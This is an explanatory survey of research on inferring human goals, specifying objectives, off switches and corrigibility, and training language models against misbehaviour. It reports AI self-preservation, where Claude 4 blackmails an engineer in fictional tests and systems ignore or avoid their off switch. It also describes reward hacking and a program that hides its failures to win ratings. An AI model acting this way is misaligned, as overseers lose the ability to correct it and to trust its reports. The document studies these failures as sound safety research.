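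A wrong assumption about where actions lead can have the same effect. In one of Skalse and Abate's examples, a person moves around a grid with a slippery floor, where a step to the right is equally likely to go straight, diagonally up or diagonally down. One possible goal gives 1 point for every move to the right, straight or diagonal. Another takes away 1 point for a straight move to the right and gives 2 for a diagonal one. Both average 1 point per attempted step to the right, and with matching penalties for moving left they produce identical behaviour. On a dry floor, where every step goes straight, they are exact opposites. An algorithm that wrongly assumes the floor is dry could therefore infer the first goal when the person has the second, which would send her left on a dry floor.

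They had guessed in their earlier paper that nearly correct discount rates and dynamics would give nearly correct goals. The later theorems show that this isn't guaranteed, and that a small change in behaviour can correspond to a large change in the goal. With β = 1, someone who values tea 0.001 more than coffee chooses tea 50.025% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses tea 49.975% of the time.

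### When the error stays in proportion

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion, although its first result is also negative. It shows that for any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, there is a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but whose goal the algorithm gets badly wrong.

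Suppose someone can set a heater's dial anywhere from 0 for cold to 1 for warm. The algorithm's model of her is almost right, but it misses that when she wants it cold, she is oddly drawn to a tiny range of settings next to 1. The range is so narrow that she rarely picks a setting in it, so the model's average error is very small. But if the algorithm sees only one setting, and that setting falls in the range, the algorithm infers that she wants it warm. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice because the habit has to coincide exactly with the data.

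Their second result rules out such habits by assuming that the logarithm of each action's probability is strongly concave in the numbers that describe the goal. Roughly, once an action has started to become less attractive as one of those numbers rises, it can't become more attractive again. They also assume that exactly one goal fits the data best. Then

expected squared error in the goal ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the person and the model,

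where c measures how strong the concavity is and the divergence is Kullback-Leibler. With c = 1 and a divergence of 0.02, the squared error is at most 0.04 on average, so the typical error is about 0.2 or less. Because the bound applies to the squared error, a designer has to cut the divergence to a quarter to halve the limit on the error itself.

The concavity condition can fail in ordinary situations. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which going up is the best move if an unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

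These results are compatible with Skalse and Abate's because the two papers measure error differently. Hong and colleagues measure the numerical distance between two reward functions, so the two people who differ by 0.001 over tea have nearly the same goal. Skalse and Abate compare rankings, so the same two people are as far apart as possible. The first measure is more sensible for a café, since serving the wrong drink leaves each customer only 0.001 worse off. The second matters more for a system that will optimise a goal as far as it can. Hong and colleagues also assume that a single goal fits best, which excludes false goals, like the one with the 890 and 1,000, that fit as well as the true one. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real cases.

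Hong and colleagues first simulated people moving around a grid who underestimated how often they would slip, or who were short-sighted in their planning. They then used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and had the algorithm infer the pad's location. Some simulated players misjudged the power of the engines, and others were still learning the game. Finally, they recorded ten people playing and trained a program to imitate them. These people tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. In all these tests, the inferred goal became more accurate as the human model did, with no sudden failures.

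This is good evidence that ordinary human errors are not adversarial. But in each experiment the algorithm had to infer only a single number, such as the position of the pad, and was given everything else about the goal, so it could not have inferred the elaborate false goals in Skalse and Abate's proofs. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible goals might avoid some of their negative results, provided the true goal is still among them. A designer who knows the form of a person's goal should therefore encode it, as with any other knowledge the algorithm doesn't yet use.

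### Default models and correct ones

Most designers use the Boltzmann model by default, whatever biases people have. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much this worsens inferences about what people want. They simulated people who were short-sighted, too optimistic, averse to losses or convinced that they could control chance, and had an algorithm infer which of 64 possible goals each one had. They used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true goal, so they could not have checked the algorithm's answers.

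The default model often did so badly that the algorithm would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its prior. In one example, a person takes a small reward nearby because she doesn't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. An algorithm that assumes she considered both rewards infers that the distant one can't be much better.

An approximately correct model was often enough. An algorithm that knew the type of bias but not its strength usually did much better than one that made the default assumption of Boltzmann rationality. Confusing two forms of short-sightedness, looking only a few steps ahead and heavily discounting the future, also did less harm than assuming Boltzmann rationality. Like Hong and colleagues' experiments, these tests used a short list of possible goals, so they don't conflict with the theorems about arbitrarily small errors.

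A biased person can reveal more about what they want than a rational one if the algorithm models the bias correctly. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into the same lane whether or not they liked speed. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead swerved out to overtake if they liked speed enough. With four possible goals, the algorithm typically gave the true one a probability of about 50% after watching the short-sighted drivers, and 25% after watching the others, which is no better than guessing. Mistakes can also show how strong a preference is. Someone who always chooses tea might prefer it slightly or greatly, but if she sometimes chooses coffee by mistake, the frequency of her mistakes indicates how much she prefers tea.

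### People who are still learning

All these models of people treat behaviour as fixed, but people often find out what they like by trying things. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who samples many kinds of film before discovering that she likes thrillers best. A recommendation system that treats her early choices as informed will misread them.

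They study what an observer can infer under two assumptions about the learner. The weaker assumption is that her average regret goes to zero. An observer who always predicts that her latest choice is her favourite then does almost as well as she does, with a total regret at most 1 greater than hers if rewards lie between 0 and 1. But in general the observer can't learn anything else. For example, someone who watches thrillers every night from the start has no regret whether she enjoys only thrillers or enjoys every kind of film equally, so the observer can't tell which is true.

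The stronger assumption is that she chooses according to the Boltzmann model, using estimates of her own tastes that become accurate over time. The observer can then count her choices and take logarithms, as with the tea drinker, and the result approaches her full set of preferences. Her early mistakes stay in the count but matter less as it grows. If 20 of her first 100 choices were experiments that misrepresent her tastes, those 20 make up only 2% of the first 1,000.

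The second guarantee requires the observer to know β, and options she rarely chooses take much longer to learn about. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also acknowledge that people don't become perfectly Boltzmann-rational even after learning. Their observer only watches, whereas a real recommendation system also influences which films she tries.

### Learning from ratings and comparisons

Developers of language models often ask people to compare two answers and then train the model to produce the kind people prefer. The usual method applies the Boltzmann formula to the two answers, the same choice model used for the shop's iced and hot tea. Freedman and colleagues note that the options in a comparison are the two items shown. This removes the shopper's problem, though a person may still overlook something in an answer.

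Combining many people's comparisons creates another error. Suppose 60% of people value answer A 3 units more than answer B, the other 40% value B 20 units more than A, and everyone chooses according to the Boltzmann model with β = 1. A wins about 57% of the comparisons, so fitting one reward function to everyone's choices gives A a reward 0.29 higher than B's. Yet on average, people value B 6.2 units more. The Boltzmann model describes each person's choices correctly, but the combined model is wrong because it leaves out who is answering, much as the shop's model left out the temperature.

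Evaluators can also have false beliefs about what they are rating. Suppose one coding program succeeds 80% of the time and reports every failure, while another succeeds 60% of the time and hides its failures. Evaluators who see only the reports, and assume a clean report means success, will rate the second program higher. An algorithm that assumes the evaluators know what happened infers that the second program does what they want. This is the same mistake as with the closed café, except that here the algorithm then trains a system to hide its failures.

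An algorithm with a model of the evaluators' beliefs could avoid this. It would interpret the high ratings as evidence that the evaluators value success, then use the true success rates to prefer the honest program. But as Steinhardt and Evans point out, nobody directly observes beliefs either. If some evaluators know about the hidden failures but want short reports anyway, the algorithm will wrongly attribute a false belief to them and override a real preference. The ratings alone can't show which explanation is right, but a designer can learn more by showing some evaluators the hidden failures and checking whether their ratings change.

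## Stating an objective when the designer knows more than it says

A designer can write an objective down instead of having a system infer what people want, but people write objectives with particular situations in mind. Suppose someone builds a robot to cross gardens. She expects only dirt paths and lawns, so her objective subtracts 1 point for each dirt cell the robot crosses and 2 for each grass cell. She leaves lava out, so the robot loses no points for crossing it and will drive into any that lies on the shortest route. A robot that optimizes this objective acts as if she didn't care about lava, even though she knew that it destroys robots.

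More optimization makes this worse when the things an objective omits use the same resources as the things it includes. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives general conditions under which optimizing any fixed, incomplete objective leads to arbitrarily large losses. For example, an imaginary library divides 12 staff hours a day among lending, events and repairs. Each activity is worth the logarithm of its hours, but the stated objective counts only lending and events.

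| Hours for lending, events and repairs | Stated objective | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 8 | 1.39 | 3.47 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| 5.5, 5.5, 1 | 3.41 | 3.41 |
| 5.99, 5.99, 0.02 | 3.58 | −0.33 |

The first change helps because repairs had more hours than they needed. After that, the stated objective keeps rising while the true value falls without limit as repair hours approach zero.

Hadfield-Menell considers two remedies. The system can leave unchanged everything the objective doesn't mention, which prevents the collapse but keeps repairs at eight hours, or people can revise the objective as the system works. He proves that combining the two reaches the best allocation if returns diminish. At each stage, the objective covers only the activity that would gain most from another hour and the one that would lose least by giving one up. The library would first move hours from repairs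 to lending, then some to events, and would approach four hours each. But at every stage someone has to identify the two activities, even if nobody thought to list them beforehand.

### Inferring the true objective from the stated one

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot treat its stated objective as evidence about what the designer wants. The strength of this evidence depends on the environment the designer had in mind, called the training environment.

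Their method starts with a model of the designer. Let w be the true objective, a list of weights for features such as dirt, grass and lava. Let s be the stated objective, and let φ(s) count how much of each feature the robot encounters when it optimizes s in the training environment. The method assumes that the designer is more likely to state an objective if it leads to behaviour that is truly good there:

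P(s given w) = e^(βw·φ(s)) ÷ Z(w).

Here w·φ(s) is the true value of that behaviour, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing objectives. Z(w) adds up e^(βw·φ) for every objective she could have stated. Bayes' rule then gives the robot's beliefs about the true objective:

P(w given s) ∝ P(w) × e^(βw·φ(s)) ÷ Z(w).

Suppose the training garden has two routes to the target, six cells of dirt or four of grass. The stated objective sends the robot along the dirt, because that route has a penalty of 6 and the grass route has a penalty of 8. If the designer really minds grass that much, then with β = 1 there is an 88% chance that she would choose an objective that leads to the dirt route. If she thinks grass is no worse than dirt, the grass route's penalty is only 4, and the chance falls to 12%. Her choice therefore multiplies the odds that she minds grass by 7.4.

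Neither route contains lava, so the probability of her choice is the same whatever she thinks of lava, and the robot's beliefs about lava stay as they were in its prior. If the garden had contained lava and her objective had sent the robot through it, that would have been some evidence that she didn't mind. Her omission of lava is informative only if she had a reason to mention it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to conversation, where "some of the apples are red" suggests that not all are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so.

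Calculating Z(w) is hard because the robot has to solve a planning problem for every objective the designer could have stated. One approximation uses a random sample of these objectives. In another, the robot works out how the stated objective would make it behave in training, treats that behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it β times, and applies inverse reinforcement learning.

The robot also needs a suitable decision rule. Suppose it faces a detour of six dirt cells or a shortcut with two dirt cells and one of lava, and it considers lava equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10. The average is zero, so a robot that maximizes expected reward takes the shortcut, as it would if it had never considered what lava is worth. A robot that plans for the worst case values the shortcut at −12 and the detour at −6, so it takes the detour.

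Worst-case planning needs a reference point, because the zero point of a reward function is arbitrary. If the robot compares every route with staying where it is, it tends to stay put when its uncertainty is high. In preliminary tests, the best reference was the average behaviour in the training environment, which made the robot fall back on routes like those the designer had approved.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. They measured how often the robot touched lava.

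In the simplest test, the robot had an indicator for each kind of terrain, and inverse reward design reliably kept it off the lava. Another test was about reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a stated objective without achieving its purpose. Examples include a vacuum cleaner that ejects dust so it can collect more, and a boat in a racing game that circles to collect points instead of finishing. In this test, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but lava registered as the target on one and as grass on the other. A robot that took the stated objective literally could head for the lava. With inverse reward design, the robot couldn't tell which sensor the designer meant it to rely on, so it went to a target that registered as one on both sensors.

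In the hardest tests, the robot had no indicator for lava, only 50 numbers describing each cell. When the designer fitted the objective directly to these numbers, using 1,000 examples of familiar terrain, the method did about as well as in the simple tests. When she instead began by training a classifier to label cells as dirt, grass or target, every method did much worse. The classifier could label lava as a target, and the robot planned using those labels.

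These results come from small maps and simulated designers. The method also relies on someone having checked the robot's behaviour in training. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up paper, spells out the assumption that the stated objective leads to approximately optimal behaviour in training. If the designer never ran the robot in the garden, the stated objective is much weaker evidence of what they want. The true objective also has to be in the hypothesis class. If the robot described terrain only by its colour, for example, a simple weighting of red, green and blue probably wouldn't capture what the designer wants. A robot that plans for the worst also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will need to ask the designer about such cases.

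### How much should a designer specify?

The designer could have avoided the trouble with lava by mentioning it. But she can't mention everything, and each additional detail could be wrong. Dennis (2023), in *On Problem Specification and Self-Referential Claims*, a thesis from the University of California, Berkeley, separates these two sources of error. He compares three policies:

- the best policy for the real problem, worth V\* on average
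- the policy the system derives from the designer's description, worth V
- the policy it would derive if someone corrected every false statement in the description but added nothing, worth V′.

The loss from saying too little is V\* − V′, and the loss from saying something wrong is V′ − V. They add up to the total loss, V\* − V.

A description of a problem can leave out most of the details and still lead to the right decision. In Dennis's example, a car's brakes fail on a hill with a cliff at the bottom. The driver can steer into a wall after 200 metres or another after 800. She should hit the first wall because the car is only getting faster, even if she doesn't know its speed, its safety features or how badly a crash would injure her. Being told the wrong speed wouldn't change that. But if the description wrongly says that the car will stop before the cliff, she may not steer into either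 wall.

The value of a detail also depends on what else the designer has said. Suppose a system takes a test with two true-or-false questions and guesses any answer it hasn't been given. If it earns 10 points for getting at least one right, the second answer adds nothing once it has the first. If it earns 10 points only for getting both right, the first answer adds 2.5 points to its expected score and the second adds 5.

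Dennis uses small games to study when a designer should stop adding information. In an invented version, a correct guess between two answers earns 10, a wrong one earns nothing, and passing earns 7. Without further information, the system treats the answers as equally likely and passes. In one game, the first answer is right 95% of the time, and telling the system this raises its average earnings by 2.5. A designer who mistakenly says 80% gets the same gain, because the system guesses whenever the stated chance is above 70%. In another game, the first answer is right 60% of the time. An accurate figure changes nothing because the system already does best by passing, but a designer who mistakenly says 75% makes it guess and lose 1 on average. The designer should therefore describe the first game and leave out the second.

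In Dennis's analysis, the designer states the most useful probabilities first, with random errors. The total loss falls at first, then rises as the remaining details become less valuable and more likely to mislead. He notes that the curve won't always have this shape. A designer can't calculate either loss exactly without knowing the truth, but can often judge whether a detail would change the system's decision and how large an error would make that detail harmful. A penalty for lava is clearly worth stating, because even a very rough one would keep the robot away.

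A different decision rule sometimes lets the designer specify less. Any model of a chess opponent that is simple enough to write down will play imperfectly, and a program that optimizes against it may not learn to play well. If the program optimizes its worst-case result instead, the designer doesn't need a model of the opponent, and the program should do well against anyone.

### Does doubt about the objective keep a system correctable?

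If a designer has left something out, people need to be able to stop the system when they notice. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, argue that a system will allow this if it is uncertain about its objective. A robot is considering an action worth U to a person. It can act immediately, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait, which gives the person a chance to switch it off. If the person always makes the right choice, the robot's gain from waiting is

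E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

The average gain from waiting for the person's decision, rather than acting immediately, is never negative. The calculation is the same as for a system that can ask its programmer a question, but with no penalty for asking. Suppose the action has a 90% chance of being worth 10 and a 10% chance of being worth −50. Acting immediately is worth 4 on average, and waiting is worth 9, because the person would prevent the bad outcome.

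People also make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 9 − 14e, so the robot should wait only if e is below about 36%. If the robot is 99.9% sure that the action is worth 10, it should wait only if e is below 0.5%. A robot with no doubt gains nothing by waiting and, if it expects any harmful mistakes, has a reason to disable the switch. That can be appropriate. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also proves that when people's choices are imperfect, a robot has a reason to leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

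A designer could make the robot defer more by making it more uncertain, but this would also make it less useful. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot performed best when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty hurt performance more when more actions were available. They also point out that the person is the robot's only source of information in their model. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the off switch, get the information it needed from them, and then decide for itself.

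### When the doubt is about the wrong things

The argument holds only if the possibilities the robot considers include the true one. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies what happens when they don't. A person gives orders, some of them mistaken, and the robot infers her preferences from them. With a correct model, the robot can do better than one that always obeys, because it learns to ignore her mistakes.

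Suppose a robot serves coffee in three sizes, and its model includes only whether a customer likes more coffee or less. Under this model, someone who likes more should order a large, and someone who likes less should order a small. A medium is never the best choice, so the robot will never bring one, however often a customer orders it. The customer may want a medium because it is the only size that fits her cup holder, but the model doesn't include that reason.

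In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots whose models left out features the person cared about obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes performed worse than a robot that always obeys. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the correct model, but their performance still approached the best possible. A designer should therefore err toward including too many features, just as with the options a person might have had.

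A wrong estimate of how often the person makes mistakes can do less harm. If the robot infers the preferences that make her orders most probable, the error only rescales those preferences, as with the tea drinker, and the robot's choices don't change. The choices of the Bayesian robot that would be best with a correct model can change, because its prior is not rescaled with them.

Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first few orders and estimates the person's preferences from each order separately. It then checks whether each estimate would have led it to follow that order. If the estimates often would not have, the robot's model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, the test improved the performance of a robot with missing features and did not change that of a robot with the right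 features.

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) shows that such safeguards can fail if the programming contains an error. In his example, a safe action is worth 1 to a person, and a risky one is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows which. In one system out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, so the system assigns the risky action a value of either 2 or 54. The faulty system is still uncertain, but both values are greater than 1, so it will choose the risky action whatever the person tells it.

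There is a 5% chance that the system is faulty and the risky action is harmful. This lowers the average result by 2.5. The other cases can't make up for that, because no outcome is worth more than 2. Carey then considers several ways to add an off switch.

| Design | What the faulty system does | Best average result for the person |
|---|---|---|
| The system decides whether to obey the switch | Ignores it | Below 0 |
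| The code forces the system to obey | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| The code forces it to obey, but it can avoid situations where the switch works | Avoids them | Below 0 |
| As above, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a working system | 0 |
| As above, with a reward that makes it indifferent, and avoidance costs a little | Shuts down | Above 0 |
| As above, with the same reward, but avoidance gains a little | Avoids the switch | Below 0 |

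The last two rows differ only in whether the system can gain slightly by avoiding the switch, for example by using its parts for something else. A designer would struggle to guarantee that no such gain exists.

Carey also describes an error that Milli and colleagues' test would miss. Suppose a system can't distinguish between two actions, one good and one bad, and so treats them as one. It correctly predicts that the person will always choose that action, so it passes the test. Then it takes over and performs the bad version every time, which means that if the good version was shutting down, it will never shut down.

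These results don't contradict the theorem about the off switch, which assumes that the robot has the right beliefs. But people most need an off switch when those beliefs are wrong. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a system that learns its objective from a person will shut down appropriately if four conditions hold. Two of these are that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the system knows what the person observes. A designer would have to establish all four before relying on the proof.

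As a remedy, Carey proposes a small module that watches for shutdown commands and can override the rest of the system. Programmers could check its code rigorously because it is simple. The rest of the system should have no incentive to remove or damage the module and a slight incentive to keep it, even if the system's prior, reward function or list of actions is wrong. Carey considers this feasible but leaves the design open, and the last rows of the table show why the incentives are hard to get right.

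Dennis suggests giving a system a belief about itself, such as "I am unlikely to be correct when I ignore direct commands". The designer wouldn't need to know which part of the system's model is wrong. Similarly, a person can tell a friend that he won't be able to fix his car's engine, even if she doesn't explain every way his repairs could fail. Dennis presents this as a direction for research, since someone still has to build a system that acts on such a belief.

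Researchers also disagree about what a correctable system should do. Under Carey's criteria, it should have no incentive to press its own off switch. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops a similar requirement, because a system whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to shut it down. The paper also allows the right response to a shutdown request to depend on the circumstances, as the car with the toddler would require.

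### Examples, reasons and rewards in language models

The developers of a language model don't write down everything they want from it either. Much of what the model learns comes from examples and rewards, which also have gaps. When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all of its training against harmful behaviour consisted of conversations with a user. In later tests where Claude 4 acted on its own in a fictional company, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to the gap in its training. They think the model fell back in unfamiliar situations on what it had learned from general text, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs.

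Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on situations similar to the tests, using only responses in which the model behaved well. This helped surprisingly little. They then generated new responses with extra instructions, such as to be honest and to respect human decisions, and removed the instructions before training. The new responses were more likely to explain the ethical reasons for behaving well.

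| Training data | Approximate size in tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | None | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar situations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with better reasons and more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

In the last dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight. These situations are quite unlike the tests, but training on them worked as well as training on the largest dataset of situations similar to the tests, and it took about one twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader set of automated checks for misbehaviour.

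The quality of the advice mattered. A language model had rewritten each response to fit the relevant part of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document about how Claude should behave and why. Without this rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19% instead of 1%. This supports the idea that models learn more from good reasons than from correct actions alone. But the rewriting may have improved the responses in other ways, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand why several of their methods work. The reasons are also explanations addressed to the user, so the experiment doesn't show that the model acts because of them.

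In another experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In further tests on a smaller model, the benefits of the constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding more varied instructions and unused software tools to the practice conversations also helped a little.

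None of this corrects a reward that leaves out what the developers know. In an invented example, a model earns 1 point for each program that passes its tests. Honest programs pass 70% of the time, and programs that detect the tests and return the expected answers pass 95% of the time. The developers may know about this trick, but training still favours it if the reward treats both kinds of program alike. If they inspect programs at random and give no points for any trick they find, they have to inspect more than about 26% of programs before honest ones earn more on average. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking in training environments that encourage it. They say that developers also need to make rewards consistent with the constitution.

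In their own work, one score didn't reflect what the developers wanted. They tried choosing training examples with a preference model, a program that Anthropic uses to rate responses during training. This worked even less well than simply selecting examples in which the model had behaved properly. They think the preference model didn't rate appropriate behaviour accurately in these situations.

How far such training carries over to new situations depends on the data. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, training on situations like the tests lowered the test scores for misbehaviour but didn't improve the results of separate audits, whereas training on advice improved both. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations like the tests, but not Claude Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations very different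 from the tests. Developers who train a model on their own test may therefore lose their best way to notice that the problem remains.
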